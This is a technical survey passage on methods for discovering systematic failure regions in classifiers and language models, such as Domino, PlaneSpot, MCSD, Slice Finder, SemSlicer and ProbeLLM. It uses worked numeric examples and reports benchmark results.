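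The setting γ determines how much weight the errors get relative to the embedding. Suppose there are two equally large clusters of stop signs, one snowy and one clear. The classifier labels 90% of the snowy cluster and 5% of the clear one "speed limit". One of the photos it mislabels this way shows a clear sign, and the photo's embedding is 1,000 times more probable in the clear cluster than in the snowy one. The wrong label is 0.9/0.05, or 18, times more probable in the snowy cluster. With γ at 1, the photo stays in the clear cluster at odds of about 56 to 1. With γ at 3, the factor of 18 becomes 18³, or 5,832, and the photo moves to the snowy cluster at odds of nearly 6 to 1, although it shows no snow.

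Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, and advise lowering it when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does well on them. A value of 10 is less extreme than the example suggests, because in an embedding with 128 dimensions the probabilities can differ by far more than a factor of 1,000. Fitting more clusters also generally makes each slice smaller, because each input's memberships add up to 1 across the clusters.

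Finally, Domino describes each slice in words. It averages the slice's embeddings, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. For a slice of snowy stop signs, the subtraction should remove "stop sign" and leave "snow". Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of a standard image classifier that had trouble with car photos taken from inside the car and with photos of racing cars.

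The cluster, not the words describing it, determines which inputs are in the slice, and it can be narrower than the true failure region. Plumb and colleagues noticed this in the Domino paper's examples. The classifier failed on people wearing glasses, but the slice showed men wearing glasses, so a user could wrongly conclude that the problem was partly about gender.

### PlaneSpot: clustering on a flat map

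Plumb and colleagues argue that clustering is easier in fewer dimensions. Their method, PlaneSpot, takes the classifier's embeddings of images from one class and reduces them to two dimensions with scvis, a technique biologists developed to identify cell types. It rescales both coordinates to between 0 and 1 and adds a third, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by an adjustable weight w. It then clusters the points with a Gaussian mixture model.

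In the experiments, w was 0.025, so a difference in confidence between 0 and 1 added only a fortieth of the map's width to the distance between two photos. When w is 0, the clusters depend only on the map. A larger w separates confident from unconfident predictions even where the images are similar.

PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit to all the points and penalises extra clusters. This is less arbitrary than having the evaluator choose the number, but the criterion doesn't measure whether the errors stop at a cluster's edge.

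PlaneSpot ranks clusters by error rate times number of errors. In the stop-sign case, snow would score 60% × 180, or 108. Snow at night would score at most 80, even if the classifier missed all 80 photos, and winter would score about 60. Snow, the correct group, would therefore rank first of the three. But PlaneSpot ranks only the clusters it has already formed, and does not compare wider and narrower versions of the same group.

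Reducing the embedding to very few dimensions helped. In 50 tests on synthetic images, PlaneSpot found 85% of the failure regions with two dimensions and 86% with four, but only 66% with eight and 53% with sixteen. The reduction method also mattered, since the share found with a standard linear projection to two dimensions was 70%.

### How much the settings change the result

Plumb and colleagues tuned all three methods on 20 other sets of synthetic images, using classifiers they had trained to fail on known groups. They counted a region as found if slices with a precision of at least 80% together covered at least 80% of it.

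| Method | Setting | Values tried | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Minimum weight | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 | 49%, 88%, 88%, 48% |
| Domino | γ | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 48%, 72%, 70%, 60% |
| PlaneSpot | w | 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 57%, 95%, 88%, 87% |

Doubling Spotlight's minimum weight from 0.02 to 0.04 lost almost half the regions. The values 0.01 and 0.02 did equally well on average but differed considerably in how well they found narrowly and broadly defined regions. A classifier can have both kinds, so there may be no single value that suits it. The researchers could choose good settings only because they had created the failures.

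Plumb and colleagues also found that, on average, 57% of the images in regions that PlaneSpot missed were in slices that merged two or more true regions, compared with 36% for Domino and 33% for Spotlight. In eight of the ten tests where PlaneSpot merged regions most, the researchers could easily see separate regions on the map. In those eight, the clustering had joined regions that the embedding kept apart.

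A single failure region can also be split into separate patches. In one classifier that failed on ties without people, photos of cats wearing ties formed a patch away from the rest of the region. A method that finds patches would probably return the cats separately, and the user would have to realise that they belong with the other ties.

The choice of embedding matters as much as these settings. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings by precision at 10, the share of a slice's ten most probable members that belong to the true region. On everyday images, the classifier's own embedding scored nearly 15 percentage points lower than CLIP. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned to rely on an attribute correlated with the class, probably because its own embedding then represents that attribute. With the synthetic shapes, however, Plumb and colleagues found that methods using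 the classifier's own embedding were less sensitive to which features defined a region.

Later methods adjust the space before clustering. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts each class's average embedding from the embedding of every image in that class, so that the clusters depend more on the surroundings than on the object. A vision-language model then writes a five-word description of a collage from each cluster. *AIA²* (2026) clusters texts by both their meaning and the classifier's predictions, since clustering by meaning alone leaves out the classifier's behaviour and clustering by predictions alone groups unrelated texts. It links each text to its nearest neighbours and looks for tightly connected communities, which can vary in size. *CB-SLICE* (2026) clusters only errors, using concepts that the classifier recognises.

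### Extending a slice to new inputs

A list of errors covers only inputs that somebody has tested, whereas a fitted cluster includes a rule for deciding whether a new input belongs to it.

Spotlight's rule is the simplest. A new input belongs to the slice if its squared distance from the centre is less than 1/τ, whether or not the classifier gets it right. An evaluator can apply this rule to unlabelled photos and use the fraction that fall inside to estimate the slice's share of expected inputs.

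Domino calculates the probability that an input belongs to a cluster by dividing the input's fit to that cluster by its total fit to all clusters. Eyuboglu and colleagues learn the clusters from one set of data and apply them to another. But the formula includes the correct label, so as it stands it can assign only labelled inputs to clusters.

The formula also uses whether the classifier was right, which can distort the extent of the slice. In the earlier example, the classifier answers "stop sign" for 10% of the snowy cluster and 95% of the clear one. If it recognises a snowy sign, a γ of 10 favours the clear cluster by a factor of about six billion, and the photo joins the clear signs unless the embedding outweighs that factor. Yet the photo belongs to the failure region, which consists of all snowy signs and has an error rate of 60%. A high γ can therefore make the region look smaller,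 and its error rate higher, than they are.

Mixture models also have to assign every input to a cluster, even if it fits none of them well. A sign covered in mud may resemble none of the clusters, but if the snowy cluster fits slightly better than the others, the model can assign the sign to it with a probability close to 1. Spotlight would give the same sign a weight of 0 if it was far from the centre. PlaneSpot can place new images on its map, but it needs to know their correct class first because it clusters one class at a time.

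### Measuring coherence without labels

To check whether a slice is coherent, Eyuboglu and colleagues compare it with groups that somebody labelled beforehand. Such a check cannot recognise a real pattern that the labels leave out. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a measure that needs no labels for the groups. It links every input in the dataset to its k nearest neighbours in an embedding:

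manifold compactness = links from one slice member to another / number of slice members

Yu and colleagues set k to 10, so a slice's compactness is the number of each photo's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice, averaged over the slice's photos. If a slice has 100 photos and 620 of their 1,000 links to nearest neighbours lead to other photos in the slice, its compactness is 6.2. "Manifold" refers to the idea that data lie on a curved surface within the embedding. Links between close neighbours follow this surface even where a straight line between distant points would cut across it.

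Yu and colleagues tested the compactness measure on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. A narrower group should be more coherent than the wider group that contains it. In samples of equal size, compactness rose every time they narrowed the group by hair colour or sex, and it was about nine times higher for blond men than for blond people in general. Variance, an ordinary measure of spread, was higher for blond men, which wrongly suggests that they are a less coherent group.

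Their algorithm, MCSD, uses compactness to find slices as well as to judge them. It gives each input a weight between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that maximise:

sum of (weight × loss) + λ × sum over links of (weight × weight of the linked input)

The weights may add up to at most a chosen share of the dataset, α, and the inputs with the highest weights form the slice. With λ at 1, an isolated error with a loss of 3 adds 3 to the total. A correct prediction with a loss of 0.1, eight links to slice members and eight links back from them adds 16.1. MCSD can therefore include correctly classified inputs if they are surrounded by slice members. This avoids the trimming that a high γ can cause in Domino.

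Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on 886 classifiers from the Domino benchmark, all with known failures. MCSD had the best precision for all three causes of failure, and the Domino method had the second best.

| Cause of the failure | Precision at 10, MCSD | Precision at 10, Domino | Compactness, MCSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute correlated with the class in training | 47.4% | 36.2% | 6.22 |
| Rare in training | 61.1% | 52.5% | 7.81 |
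| Wrong labels in training | 60.6% | 51.7% | 8.71 |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, as expected of an algorithm that maximises it. The precision figures are better evidence because they come from labels that MCSD did not use. They also support compactness as a measure, since the four methods compared rank in the same order by compactness and by precision for two of the three causes.

On the full CelebA dataset, a classifier recognised 76.4% of blond people as blond. MCSD found a slice where it recognised 33.8%, and the sample photos that the researchers show from that slice are all of men. In driving scenes, MCSD found that a detector did worse on pedestrians and traffic lights at night. The method works for detectors because it needs only the loss for each input, whereas Domino and PlaneSpot need a classifier's predictions.

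Compactness is much less useful for finding where a failure region ends. The whole dataset has a compactness of exactly 10, the maximum, because every neighbour is in it. Slices must therefore be the same size for a fair comparison, and the evaluator has to choose that size. MCSD always fills its quota, because adding an input never lowers the total. Yu and colleagues set α to 5% for smaller datasets and 1% for larger ones, based on experience. They also tried other values on the blond people in CelebA:

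| Slice size (α) | Accuracy in the slice | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 46.2% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 19.2% | 3.31 |
| 3% | 22.8% | 5.84 |
| 5% | 33.8% | 8.09 |
| 10% | 48.9% | 8.07 |
| 20% | 56.6% | 7.40 |
| 30% | 67.7% | 7.54 |

Neither column shows a clear edge to the failure region. Beyond 1%, accuracy rises gradually towards the overall figure, as it would if the slice were taking in more photos that the classifier handles well. Compactness hardly changes between 5% and 30%, but random slices of those sizes would score about 0.5 and 3, so a score near 8 is much more impressive for the smaller slice.

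MCSD returns a list of inputs but no rule for deciding whether a new input belongs to the slice. To extend the slice to the test set, Yu and colleagues train a small neural network to distinguish the embeddings of inputs in the slice from the rest. They then take the test inputs that the network rates most likely to belong, again up to the chosen share.

A person can also extend the slice by working out what its members have in common. When the researchers retrained the CelebA classifier, they added photos of blond men in general and the photos in a second slice, which showed non-blond women in a vintage style. The classifier had done worse on these women than on other people without blond hair. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% after adding the same number of random photos. The researchers selected the blond men using the dataset's own labels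 for hair and sex, so this part of the improvement depended on a person recognising the pattern as well as on the cluster.

### Adding reports and scan details to chest X-rays

An embedding of the image alone may miss what a group of patients has in common, even when it is in their records. Liu and colleagues extend Domino to also use the radiologist's report and the metadata stored with the scan, such as the view direction. They turn the metadata into short sentences and embed all three sources with BioMedCLIP, a medical counterpart of CLIP. They join the embeddings with equal weights, reduce the number of dimensions, and fit Domino's mixture model with γ at 10. An input belongs to a slice if its membership probability exceeds a threshold, so the threshold also affects the slice's extent.

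To explain a slice, the method compares the words in the slice's reports and metadata with those for correctly classified patients in the same class. Words more typical of the slice suggest what went wrong.

Liu and colleagues created three failures using MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They trained one classifier on data in which medical devices mostly appeared in patients without a collapsed lung. They trained a second to detect enlarged hearts, using data in which only 2% of the positive examples were side views. They trained a third to detect abnormal findings in general, after giving 30% of the positive front views the wrong label. They repeated each experiment 100 times, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images, and made the failing group 20% of the test set.

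The table gives the average precision at 10. The baseline, which uses no clustering, is the share of all misclassified images that had the attribute behind the failure.

| Embedding | Devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Image and metadata | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Image, report and metadata | 57% | 74% | 51% |
| Report and metadata | 55% | 85% | 74% |
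| Metadata only | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| Baseline | 47% | 30% | 67% |

Adding metadata to the image helped in all three cases, but using all three sources was never best. The 91% for side views is less impressive because the metadata include the view itself. The comparison with the baseline also somewhat favors the method, because in each run Liu and colleagues fitted up to five slices and reported the one with the highest precision, which an evaluator could not identify without knowing the answer.

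The explanations were mostly informative. They included "tube" and "line" for the failure involving devices, and "lateral" for the side views. The word for the wrong labels was "portable", which is indirectly related because portable X-rays are taken from the front.

Results were worst with wrong labels. With metadata alone, more than half the runs produced no valid slice. Liu and colleagues explain that the mixture model tends to form large clusters, and that errors on patients without any finding outnumbered those in the failing group. All the embeddings did better when the failing group made up 30% of the test set instead of 20%. In a single preliminary run, clustering only the misclassified images within each class more than doubled the precision for every embedding except metadata alone.

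Each test set had 60 images from the failing group, but precision at 10 is computed from only ten images, so we can infer little about the method's recall from these results.

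## Failure regions as everything that fits a description

A cluster of errors is hard to act on if nobody can say what the errors have in common. On the description view, a failure region is usable only once someone has described it, and it includes every input that fits the description, even those the classifier gets right. If the description is "snow on the sign", the region includes the 120 snowy signs that the classifier recognised as well as the 180 that it missed.

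Membership in the region therefore does not depend on the classifier's answers, whereas in Domino it can when γ is high. An evaluator can also apply the description to unlabelled photos, as with Spotlight's rule, but choosing the description is difficult.

### Widening a description

The evaluator's 20 known misses all show snowy signs at night, so "snow at night" is a natural first description. Suppose the classifier misses 48 of the 80 photos that fit it. Suppose also that 1,000 of the 10,000 photos were taken in winter, instead of the 600 assumed earlier, and that winter photos without snow are no harder to classify than other photos without snow.

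| Description | Photos | Missed | Error rate | Error rate in the added photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow at night | 80 | 48 | 60% | |
| Snow | 300 | 180 | 60% | 60% (132 of 220) |
| Winter | 1,000 | 203 | 20% | 3.3% (23 of 700) |

Dropping "at night" from the description adds 220 daytime photos and leaves the error rate at 60%, so darkness was not part of the problem. Widening the description again, from snow to winter, adds 700 photos that the classifier handles as well as any others. These lower the error rate to 20%, so "winter" is too wide.

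The last column is the one to watch, because winter as a whole still clears the ten-point margin.

This test only covers the descriptions that somebody tries. "Something covering part of the sign" is also wider than "snow", and includes signs with mud or stickers on them. If the classifier misses 60% of those too, "snow" was too narrow a description.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) provides real figures for the same exercise. A language model answered 160 questions that asked it to find a code in a document with linked tables. Forty of the questions were indirect and required a long chain of lookups, and the model got 29 of them wrong (72.5%). Dropping "indirect" from the description adds 40 questions, and the published error rates imply that the model got 23 of these wrong (57.5%). It got only 6 of the remaining 80 wrong (7.5%). "Long chain of lookups" is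 therefore the better description, even though the narrower one has a higher error rate.

### Searching the columns of a table

Descriptions are easiest to generate when the data are in a table, because each column supplies conditions such as "education = doctorate". *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, which searches combinations of these conditions.

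Its main search starts with every description that has a single condition. A description qualifies if the classifier's loss is significantly higher in the group than in the rest of the data, and if the difference is large enough. Slice Finder adds a second condition only to the descriptions that did not qualify, then a third, and stops when it has as many groups as the user asked for. It measures the size of the difference as follows:

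effect size = √2 × (average loss in the group − average loss in the rest) / √(variance in the group + variance in the rest)

An effect size of 1 means the averages are about one standard deviation apart. If each missed stop sign counts as a loss of 1 and each recognised sign as 0, the effect size is 1.47 for snow at night, 1.54 for snow and 0.55 for winter.

Slice Finder lists shorter descriptions first and, among those of equal length, larger groups first. It leaves out any description that would still qualify with a condition removed, so it omits "snow at night" if "snow" qualifies. This is a good safeguard against overly narrow slices, like "zebras with people".

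The same rules can also produce a group that is too wide. At a minimum effect size of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in some of their experiments, both winter and snow qualify, and winter comes first because it is larger. At 0.6, only snow qualifies. The user sets this minimum with a slider, and so partly determines the extent of the region. If the table had columns for season and temperature but none for snow, a search at 0.4 would stop at "winter" without testing "winter and below freezing", which might match the actual failures much more closely.

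A search through many descriptions will also turn up some that look bad by chance. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% risk of at least one. Slice Finder controls this risk with alpha-investing, which starts with a budget for false alarms. Each test spends some of the budget, and each description that passes adds to it. This aims to keep the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction of the expected number of discoveries. Unlike many corrections, alpha-investing can be used without knowing the number of tests in advance. Slice Finder tests large groups with short descriptions first, partly because they are the most likely to pass and add to the budget.

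Chung and colleagues tried Slice Finder on a classifier that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The top five groups, out of about 30,000 people, were:

| Description | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain of 3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain of 4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

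The husbands and wives add up to 13,869 people, nearly all of the married group, so the first three rows probably describe the same failure. The last two rows may be parts of a wider problem with capital gains, but this search could only match exact values in that column. Chung and colleagues list merging slices as future work.

They also compared Slice Finder with ordinary clustering, whose clusters had an average effect size of about zero. This is weak evidence against the methods in the previous section, since the clustering ignored errors. In another test, they planted failures by corrupting the labels of randomly chosen groups, and Slice Finder recovered these groups much more accurately than clustering did. But the groups were defined by combinations of column values, which favours Slice Finder because it searches such combinations.

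### Labelling text and photos to fit a description

Photos do not come labeled as showing snow, and texts are rarely labeled by subject. Keyword search is a poor substitute for such labels. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) searched a set of hotel reviews for the word "location" and found only 5.9% of the reviews about a hotel's location. They then read 30% of the relevant reviews and wrote six search patterns, which still found only 65% of them.

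SemSlicer has a language model label every text in the dataset. The user supplies a criterion, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question. It can add eight example answers from a stronger model, and a person can edit the question. A smaller, cheaper model then answers the question for each text, and the texts that get a "yes" form the slice.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups in four datasets where the true membership was already known. They scored it by F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. The best version, in which a person edited the question, averaged 75.9%, and the best fully automatic version averaged 71.6%. The automatic version scored 85.4% on sentences written to test hate-speech detectors, but only 56.8% on real online comments. Labelling 6,000 comments for one criterion cost between $0.26 and $9.56,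 compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers. Newer models outperform the ones tested, so a current version would probably be more accurate.

The case for labelling the whole dataset is that automatically discovered slices are often incomplete. Yang and colleagues argue that methods such as Domino and Spotlight look for areas where the classifier does badly, but do not check that these areas cover the whole of any group a person could name. They add, citing Johnson and colleagues, that a classifier that fails on a discovered slice often does not fail on the complete group. They therefore treat a discovered slice as a source of hypotheses. If a cluster consists of snowy signs at night, the evaluator should label the whole dataset for snow and check whether the error rate is still high across all the snowy signs.

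The labeller also makes mistakes, and these distort the estimate most when the group is rare. Suppose a labeller recognises 90% of the snowy signs and wrongly tags 5% of the others. It tags 270 snowy photos and 485 photos without snow. The region now appears to have 755 photos instead of 300, and an error rate of 24% instead of 60%. A fall in error rate can therefore mean either that the description is too wide or that the labeller tags slightly too many photos. Labeller error is easy to check for by hand, since only about a third of the tagged photos would show any snow.

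The classifiers did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 groups. SemSlicer's slices revealed all seven and produced one false alarm, but some of the accuracy estimates were well off. In the false alarm, a classifier's accuracy on sentences about gay people was estimated at 63.8% but was actually 70.6%. On hotel reviews about the restaurant, a group of only about 34, another classifier's accuracy was estimated at 74.2%, while the true figure was 63.6%. Errors of this size matter if the evaluator uses a ten-point gap to decide what counts as a systematic failure.

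The human labels for which comments belonged in a slice were also imperfect. Yang and colleagues looked at 40 comments that SemSlicer had apparently put in a slice by mistake, and judged that 24 did belong there. The original labellers had missed indirect references, such as "scripture" in a comment about Christians.

### When the right description is missing

A search can return only descriptions that it can express. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing methods often rely on predefined collections of descriptions, and CB-SLICE is limited to concepts that the classifier recognises. A person may also choose the wrong words at first. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". Seeing these, the researcher realised that the texts of interest were about power imbalance, and SemSlicer produced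 new slices in seven minutes.

GH-ESD, the method of Zhang et al., addresses the problem by using whole phrases as descriptions. It is for models that locate objects in a photo, either by drawing a box around each one (detection) or by marking its exact pixels (segmentation). A language model lists conditions likely to make the task hard, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model also captions parts of sample photos, and the language model turns features that recur in the captions into further descriptions.

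GH-ESD then asks the vision-language model whether each object fits each description, and converts the probabilities of the two answers into a score:

matching score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If a description captures a real failure, errors should become more common as the score rises. GH-ESD sorts the objects that score above 0.5, measures the slope of error against score in a sliding window, and keeps the description if the steepest slope is above 0.2. "Dumpsters that look like trucks" passed, while "very distant cars" failed because the errors followed no consistent trend. There were too few cars behind trees to judge that description. Using the steepest of many slopes makes false alarms more likely, since a description can pass if chance produces a steep slope in just one window. But a more conventional test based on rank correlation gave almost the same results.

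For the evaluation, three researchers studied the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model on more than 12,000 photos and defined 42 types of failure. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these types. For detection, GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 73%. The best earlier method, HiBug2, which describes objects by combinations of tags, had 63%. For segmentation, GH-ESD had 80.5%.

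The descriptions differed more than these scores suggest. GH-ESD produced 102 descriptions for the detectors. A language model judged that 74% of them matched a true type of failure and that together they covered 90% of the types. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% matched, and together they covered 71% of the types. Tags such as "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't specify which object is in front, so they cannot express "bicycle partly hidden by a person".

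These results are good evidence that a richer vocabulary helps find more kinds of failure, but much weaker evidence about how far each failure extends, because precision at 10 reveals little about recall. The benchmark also makes boundaries look sharper than they are, since Zhang et al. replaced every prediction outside the 42 types with the correct answer. They acknowledge that recall depends on how finely one describes the slices, and that automatically generated descriptions may be incomplete. GH-ESD found nothing for one of the segmentation failures, surfboards on land.

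A description can also be applied to new data. Zhang et al. took "bicycle partly hidden by a person" from the benchmark, used it to score a separate set of training photos, and gave more weight in retraining to the photos that fitted it. This raised a detector's average precision on bicycles, a standard measure of detection quality, from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining raised it to 28.6. The weighted retraining also used a learning rate five times as high, so the description may not account for the whole difference.

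### When several descriptions fit the same errors

Another way to get a description is to learn it from the errors. Collevati, Eiter and Higuera's *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery* represents each image as a list of facts, such as the type, colour and direction of every vehicle in it. A rule-learning program then looks for short rules that cover the images the classifier got wrong and exclude those it got right.

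This could easily produce rules that are too narrow, because a failure region usually contains many correct predictions. The programs therefore tolerate exceptions. One of them, FastLAS, assigned a penalty of 4 points for each error no rule covered, 2 points for each correct prediction a rule covered, and a small penalty for each rule. A rule therefore lowers the total penalty only if more than about one third of the predictions it covers are errors. In the stop-sign case, ignoring the per-rule penalty, a rule for snow lowers the total by 4 × 180 − 2 × 120, or 480 points. A rule for snow at night lowers it by 128, and a rule for winter raises it by 782. Snow is the best of the three, but a rule for snow would raise the total if the classifier missed only 30% of snowy signs.

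Collevati and colleagues generated images of vehicles and made certain types extremely rare in the training data. One of these was the utility bike, which the detector then often confused with a mountain bike. Almost 99% of the rules for the affected class mentioned utility bikes. About a third of the rules also specified that the bike faced north, and another third that it faced south. The researchers kept these narrower rules, although they had made utility bikes rare regardless of direction.

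Both descriptions fit the errors, but later results suggest that direction did matter. After retraining with 500 extra images of utility bikes facing north or south, the detector recognised 94% of the affected class, up from 80%. Of the new rules, 85% specified utility bikes facing north. If the narrower rules had missed much of the problem, most of the remaining errors should have involved bikes facing other ways. Adding another 500 images of north-facing utility bikes raised the share recognised to 98%.

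The method also worked on real photos of 11 types of vehicle, where the rules mostly named the types the researchers had made rare. Adding photos of those types raised accuracy from 80.3% to 90.6%, although accuracy on vans fell by about two points. But GPT-4.1 had to draft the facts for each photo, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The rules also cannot yet express relations between objects, such as one vehicle being next to another.

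With enough candidate descriptions, some will fit the errors by chance. To guard against this, Repantis and colleagues developed a check called JANUS. It randomly shuffles which examples a description applies to, many times, to measure how large a gap in error rates can arise by chance. A description whose gap stands out from the shuffled results must then show a gap of at least ten points, in the same direction, on a separate set of examples. In the table-lookup test, six descriptions passed. Five involved long chains of lookups, so they probably reflected one failure, and counting them separately would overstate the number of failures.

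JANUS confirmed none of the 48 descriptions that the researchers tested on samples from two public benchmarks. The errors may still be systematic, because the samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations with samples of the same sizes, JANUS confirmed a real ten-point gap less than 4% of the time. To be confirmed in 80% of runs, the gap had to be about 36 points for one sample size and 46 for the other.

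More data of the same kind will not always settle which description is right. If every snowy photo in the dataset also has a grey sky, "snow" and "snow under a grey sky" match the same photos and so have the same error rate. The evaluator needs a photo of a snowy sign in sunshine to tell them apart.

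## Finding the boundary by testing new inputs

If no photo in the dataset shows a snowy sign in sunshine, the evaluator can take one, or add snow to a sunny photo with an image editor, and see how the classifier labels it. On the testing view, this is how to find the edge of any failure region, since a fixed dataset may contain no inputs near it. The evaluator makes inputs that differ more and more from a known failure and tests them until the failures stop.

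### Failure regions in software

The approach comes from software testing, where running a program on a new input takes little effort. For example, a program that computes a function of two numbers may have a fault in its code that makes some of its results wrong. In *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) describe the failing inputs by two properties. The first is the failure rate, which is the number of failing inputs divided by the number of possible inputs. It measures the size of the failure region, not how often the program fails inside it.

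The failure pattern is the shape and position of the region where inputs fail. The region may be a block, where both numbers lie in certain ranges, or a strip, where one number lies in a narrow range and the other can take any value. Failures may also occur at scattered points, but blocks and strips are more common, according to earlier research that Huang and colleagues cite. An input close to a failing one will therefore usually fail too.

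The simplest way to map a region is to test every input within a fixed distance of a known failure. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier method that does this for whole numbers. In their example, a distance of 2 takes 11 tests and finds 4 failing inputs, while a distance of 4 takes 51 tests and finds 12. The chosen distance limits how large the region can appear. The method also cannot handle decimals, because there are too many to test.

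### Stepping outwards from one failure

Huang and colleagues' Search for Boundary method tests inputs along straight lines from a known failure. It picks a direction and a step length, then tests the input one step away. If that input fails too, the search takes another step of the same length. If it passes, the search has crossed the edge of the failing region, so it halves the step length and moves back, repeating this until an input fails. It then halves the step length again and turns outwards. The search stops after 20 passes in a row and takes the last failing input as a point on the edge.

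Suppose both inputs to a program run from 0 to 100, and the program fails whenever the first is between 33 and 83 and the second is between 20 and 60. The failure region measures 50 by 40, so the failure rate is 2,000/10,000, or 20%. The tester knows only that the program fails at (60, 40) and searches to the right with a first step of 32.

| Test | First input | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
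| 1 | 92 | Pass | Back 16 |
| 2 | 76 | Fail | Out 8 |
| 3 | 84 | Pass | Back 4 |
| 4 | 80 | Fail | Out 2 |
| 5 | 82 | Fail | Out 2 |
| 6 | 84 | Pass | Back 1 |
| 7 | 83 | Fail | Out 0.5 |

After seven tests, the tester knows that the edge lies between 83 and 84. Searching in the other three directions gives edge points at about (33, 40), (60, 60) and (60, 20). The four points form a diamond with an area of 1,000, half that of the true region. The search then starts again from the new points. Moving up and down from (83, 40) leads to two corners of the rectangle, and doing the same from (33, 40) leads to the other two. The shape enclosing all the points now covers the whole region.

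To measure accuracy, Huang and colleagues divide the area of the shape they found by the area of the true region. They assume that the true region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two failing inputs stays inside it, so the shape they find lies entirely within the region. In the terms used for slices, the shape's precision is 100% and its accuracy equals its recall. If the region bends inwards, the shape can also include inputs that pass.

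The method has three versions. One searches only along the axes, as in the example, and another adds the diagonals. The third always starts from the first failure and makes each new direction as different as possible from those already used. Huang and colleagues tried all three versions in 504 simulated settings and on six real programs with planted faults, repeating each test 3,000 times.

On each of the six programs, at least one version recovered nearly the whole region if it collected enough edge points, but no version was always the best. In simulations where the region was 100 times as long as it was wide, the versions with fixed directions recovered anywhere from less than 10% of it to all of it, depending on its tilt. The tilt made little difference to the version with varied directions. On a program with four inputs, only the axis version recovered close to 100% of the region, and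 it needed at least 2,000 edge points. The failure there depended on only one input, which suits a search along the axes.

Because of the stopping rule, each edge point takes at least 20 tests, so 2,000 points take at least 40,000. Small programs run fast enough for this. On the same four-input program, the version with varied directions found 5,000 edge points in about 0.6 seconds. This many tests would be impractical if a person had to supply the correct label for every input.

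### Why classifiers are harder to map

Accuracy fell in the simulations as the number of inputs rose from two to four. Huang and colleagues explain that the same number of edge points had to cover more directions. Two axes divide the space around a failure into four sections, so 1,000 edge points give 250 per section. Four axes make 16 sections with about 63 points each, and ten make 1,024 sections with about one point each.

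The diamond in the example, formed from edge points along the axes, recovers half of the rectangle. The same method recovers only a sixth of a box in three dimensions, a twenty-fourth in four, and less than a millionth in ten. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and changing them in an arbitrary direction mostly adds noise. To test a photo classifier this way, the evaluator first needs a few meaningful quantities to vary, such as the depth of snow or the height of the sun.

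A classifier's failures are also less regular. Search for Boundary assumes that every input in the region fails, but the stop-sign classifier recognises 40% of snowy signs. A search that turned back at the first correct answer would often stop well inside the region. The evaluator could instead test five different photos at each step and count the step as inside the region if the classifier misses at least two. If the error rates are 60% for snowy signs and 3.3% for other signs, and the results are independent, this rule is right for 91% of steps inside the region and 99% of steps outside it. It requires five times as many tests as using one photo per step.

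If each test takes a lot of time or computation, the tester can fit a faster model to a sample of results and search that instead. *SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024) does this for hardware designs at Intel. It looks for parameter ranges that explain a failure, then refines the model with new results from the real system.

Huang and colleagues also assume there is only one failure region. For multiple regions, they suggest running the search separately in each, but this requires a known failure in every one. The search cannot reveal how many regions remain undiscovered. Some software testers treat this problem like the one ecologists face when estimating the number of unseen species.

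### Writing new questions for a language model

Language models are easier to test than photo classifiers in one respect, because anyone can write a new input. It is harder to decide which question is one step away from another and to know the right answer. *ProbeLLM*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a second language model for both tasks. This generator writes questions with definite answers, and can run code or search the web to check the answers. A judge, GPT-5.2, then compares the tested model's answers with the reference answers.

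The method starts from benchmark questions that the model got wrong, and then searches in two ways. The broad search is meant to find new failure regions. It groups the questions asked so far, shows the generator one typical question from each group, and asks for a question on a different topic. The local search is meant to fill in known failure regions, so it takes one question and changes details such as names or attributes while keeping the topic.

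ProbeLLM decides where to spend the next test by scoring each option:

score = failures found / tests run + β × √(ln(all tests at this level) / tests run)

This is a form of the bandit rule that Lakkaraju and colleagues used, where β sets how much to add for uncertainty. Suppose the broad search has found six failures in ten tests and the local search has found one in two. With β at 0.5, the broad search scores 0.60 + 0.25, or 0.85, and the local search scores 0.50 + 0.56, or 1.06. The local search gets the next test even though its failure rate is lower. ProbeLLM then uses the same rule to choose which earlier question to build on.

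After testing, ProbeLLM groups the failures. Embedding the questions alone would mostly group them by topic, so a language model first describes how each wrong answer differs from the right one, and ProbeLLM embeds each question together with its description. Two questions about databases can then end up in different groups if the tested model made different mistakes on them. The clustering algorithm forms groups where failures are dense and leaves out isolated ones.

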